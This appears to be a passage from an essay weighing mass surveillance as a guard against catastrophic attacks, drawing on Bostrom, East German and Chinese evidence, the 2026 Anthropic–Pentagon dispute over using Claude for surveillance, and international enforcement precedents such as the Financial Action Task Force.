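Bostrom suggests that surveillance might encourage useful activities that a lack of trust now prevents. The East German results are evidence against this, although informers may damage trust more than cameras do. A Stasi informer was often a friend or colleague, and the Stasi punished opinions as well as crimes. The results are more worrying for mutual monitoring, which depends on people reporting their suspicions to the authorities. If a state recruits neighbours as informers, fewer people might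 come forward on their own a generation later.

China offers evidence on newer technology. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. The economists tested whether the technology worked by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually brings people out led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology.

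This evidence is indirect, since places that bought more AI may have tightened control in other ways too, but it suggests that surveillance can reduce protest. Protesters have to gather in public, where cameras can record their faces, but someone preparing an attack alone can stay indoors. A system could therefore suppress dissent effectively while doing little to prevent mass murder, and its owners would still have a reason to keep it.

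The contracts also helped the companies that won them, which produced about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after their first contract than before, including products for ordinary customers. A later government would find it harder to give up political control that also strengthens an industry.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over an AI contract raised the question of who decides how far a government may use AI to watch its own citizens. Anthropic's terms prohibited the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February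 he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

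ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026) reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and that it was illegal. Parnell and Amodei could both be right, because the law may forbid "mass surveillance" without that term covering the analysis of purchased records. A promise to obey the law would then leave the department free to analyse them. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) noted that Congress had set no clear limits.

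The government also appealed to democracy. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Amodei replied that the company had never objected to particular military operations. In the court record, however, the Pentagon cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

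On 4 March the Department of War notified Anthropic that it was a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said had previously been used only for adversaries of the United States. He wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label covered only customers' use of Claude in work done directly for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws.

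The courts disagreed. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an over-restricted model would shut down during a military operation. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's motives but considered them irrelevant under the law at issue. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

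On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree.

These rulings do not show that the department was conducting or planning mass surveillance. The dispute does show that one supplier can do little to restrain a government that has others. *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (Altoona Mirror, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal in March that effectively replaced Claude in classified systems. Axios found that the deal, as first announced, did not explicitly rule out the use of purchased data. A limit written into law would bind the department and every supplier. It would also answer Blanche's objection, because elected representatives would have set it.

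### Whether surveillance could create attackers

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that heavy surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance grows into tyranny, tyranny drives more people to want destruction, and governments respond with more surveillance. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity and later invites hostile aliens to invade the Earth.

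How much this would matter depends on how well the surveillance works. If monitoring stopped 99 per cent of attempts, it would have to make attempts more than a hundred times as common to do more harm than good. If it stopped only half, doubling the number of attempts would cancel the benefit. Past performance is much closer to the lower figure, so the increase in attempts wouldn't need to be large to cancel the benefit.

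Ćirković supports the idea with a novel and theories of totalitarianism, not data on real attackers. He notes that even in the novel, an American billionaire joins the same cause because of radical environmentalism. Some real people who turned against surveillance, such as Binney and the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, exposed it without turning to violence. Researchers could test the idea much as Lichter and colleagues tested the effects on trust, by checking whether violent extremism later grew faster in more heavily monitored places than in similar places nearby.

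Even without such evidence, the idea gives a government that cares only about safety a reason not to humiliate or punish the innocent people its monitors flag. Ćirković also thinks that people who hate tyranny may still have moral convictions that make them easier to win back.

### Bostrom's case for starting in calm times

In response to the fear of tyranny, Bostrom argues that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might forestall a harsher one built in a panic. He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before anyone could use the system, and releasing to each official only the information they legitimately need. Even if building the system raised the overall risk of tyranny, he thinks the extra protection might justify that risk.

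He also quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory home cameras that officials were allowed to turn on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and someone acting from panic or malice could later use them without a warrant.

To support Bostrom's reply, we would need cases where the limits on a careful system survived an emergency, and cases where having such a system kept a government from building a worse one. ThinThread counts against him, because the programme the NSA built after the September 2001 attacks left out ThinThread's masking. Bostrom could answer that ThinThread was only a prototype, and that no law required the agency to keep its protections. A better test would compare countries that had strict, working surveillance laws before a major attack with countries that did not, and see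 which expanded surveillance less.

The history of the NSA's phone records programme is more encouraging, at least about whether a democracy can withdraw surveillance powers. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, but only after Snowden had revealed the programme to the public, and nearly fourteen years after the September 11 attacks that prompted it.

Courts may also be least willing to enforce limits when a country feels threatened. In April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the department "during an active military conflict". That may be reasonable in a contract dispute, but if courts treated limits on surveillance the same way, the limits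 would be weakest in the kind of crisis Bostrom wants to prepare for.

### One country that does not monitor

Most crimes hurt people near the criminal, so one country's poor policing is mainly its own problem. A germ that could kill billions would change that. Bostrom writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to go without continuous surveillance or some equally reliable safeguard. He compares even a well-governed state that refuses because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

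Suppose every country monitors its people perfectly except one, which has 82 million people, about 1 per cent of the world's population. If attackers are equally common everywhere and stay at home, 1 per cent of attempts succeed. With one attempt every ten years worldwide, the median time until a catastrophe is about 700 years. If one in ten attackers from the monitored countries moves to the unmonitored one first, nearly 11 per cent of attempts succeed, and the median falls to about 64 years.

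Bostrom's most direct solution is a world authority that could compel every state to take part. It would also have every weakness that Hanson and Caplan describe. Creating it might be as dangerous as living under it, because states that feared a takeover could attack first. Peterson and her co-authors think it could be fatal even to let a sudden move to a single power seem plausible. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. No other country could then correct its mistakes.

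Inspection treaties keep countries independent, which Caplan's estimates suggest is a large advantage. But they depend on consent, and members can leave. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared a similar demand in return.

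These treaties mostly deal with what governments and large plants do. To enforce a duty to monitor individuals, inspectors would have to find out how well each country's police could detect one person working in a spare room. The United Nations Security Council came closest to imposing such a duty in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from groups and individuals. The resolution created no inspectorate and relies heavily on states' own reports.

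Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he considers it equally plausible that stronger control at home would make conflict between states worse. The bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people.

Leading powers can also pressure other countries without a world government. The best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989. It reviews how well countries detect money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with a listed country, so its government has a strong reason to improve. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the task force's standards, which require banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments.

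This shows that a few rich countries can get nearly every state to monitor private individuals, but not that the monitoring works well enough. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. A country can pass the right laws but enforce them badly, or stay on the blacklist for years, as North Korea has. If a nuclear-armed state will not give way, leading powers have few stronger measures that don't risk war.

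Pressure works best when the United States and China apply it together, since a country that one of them punishes can often turn to the other. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should always remain under human control, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

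The incident channel could help if an AI-assisted attack crossed a border and each government suspected the other. But the public accounts of the talks mention no inspections and no common policy towards countries that refuse to cooperate. The talks also concern AI, so they don't settle what either power would do about a country that failed to supervise its biological laboratories.
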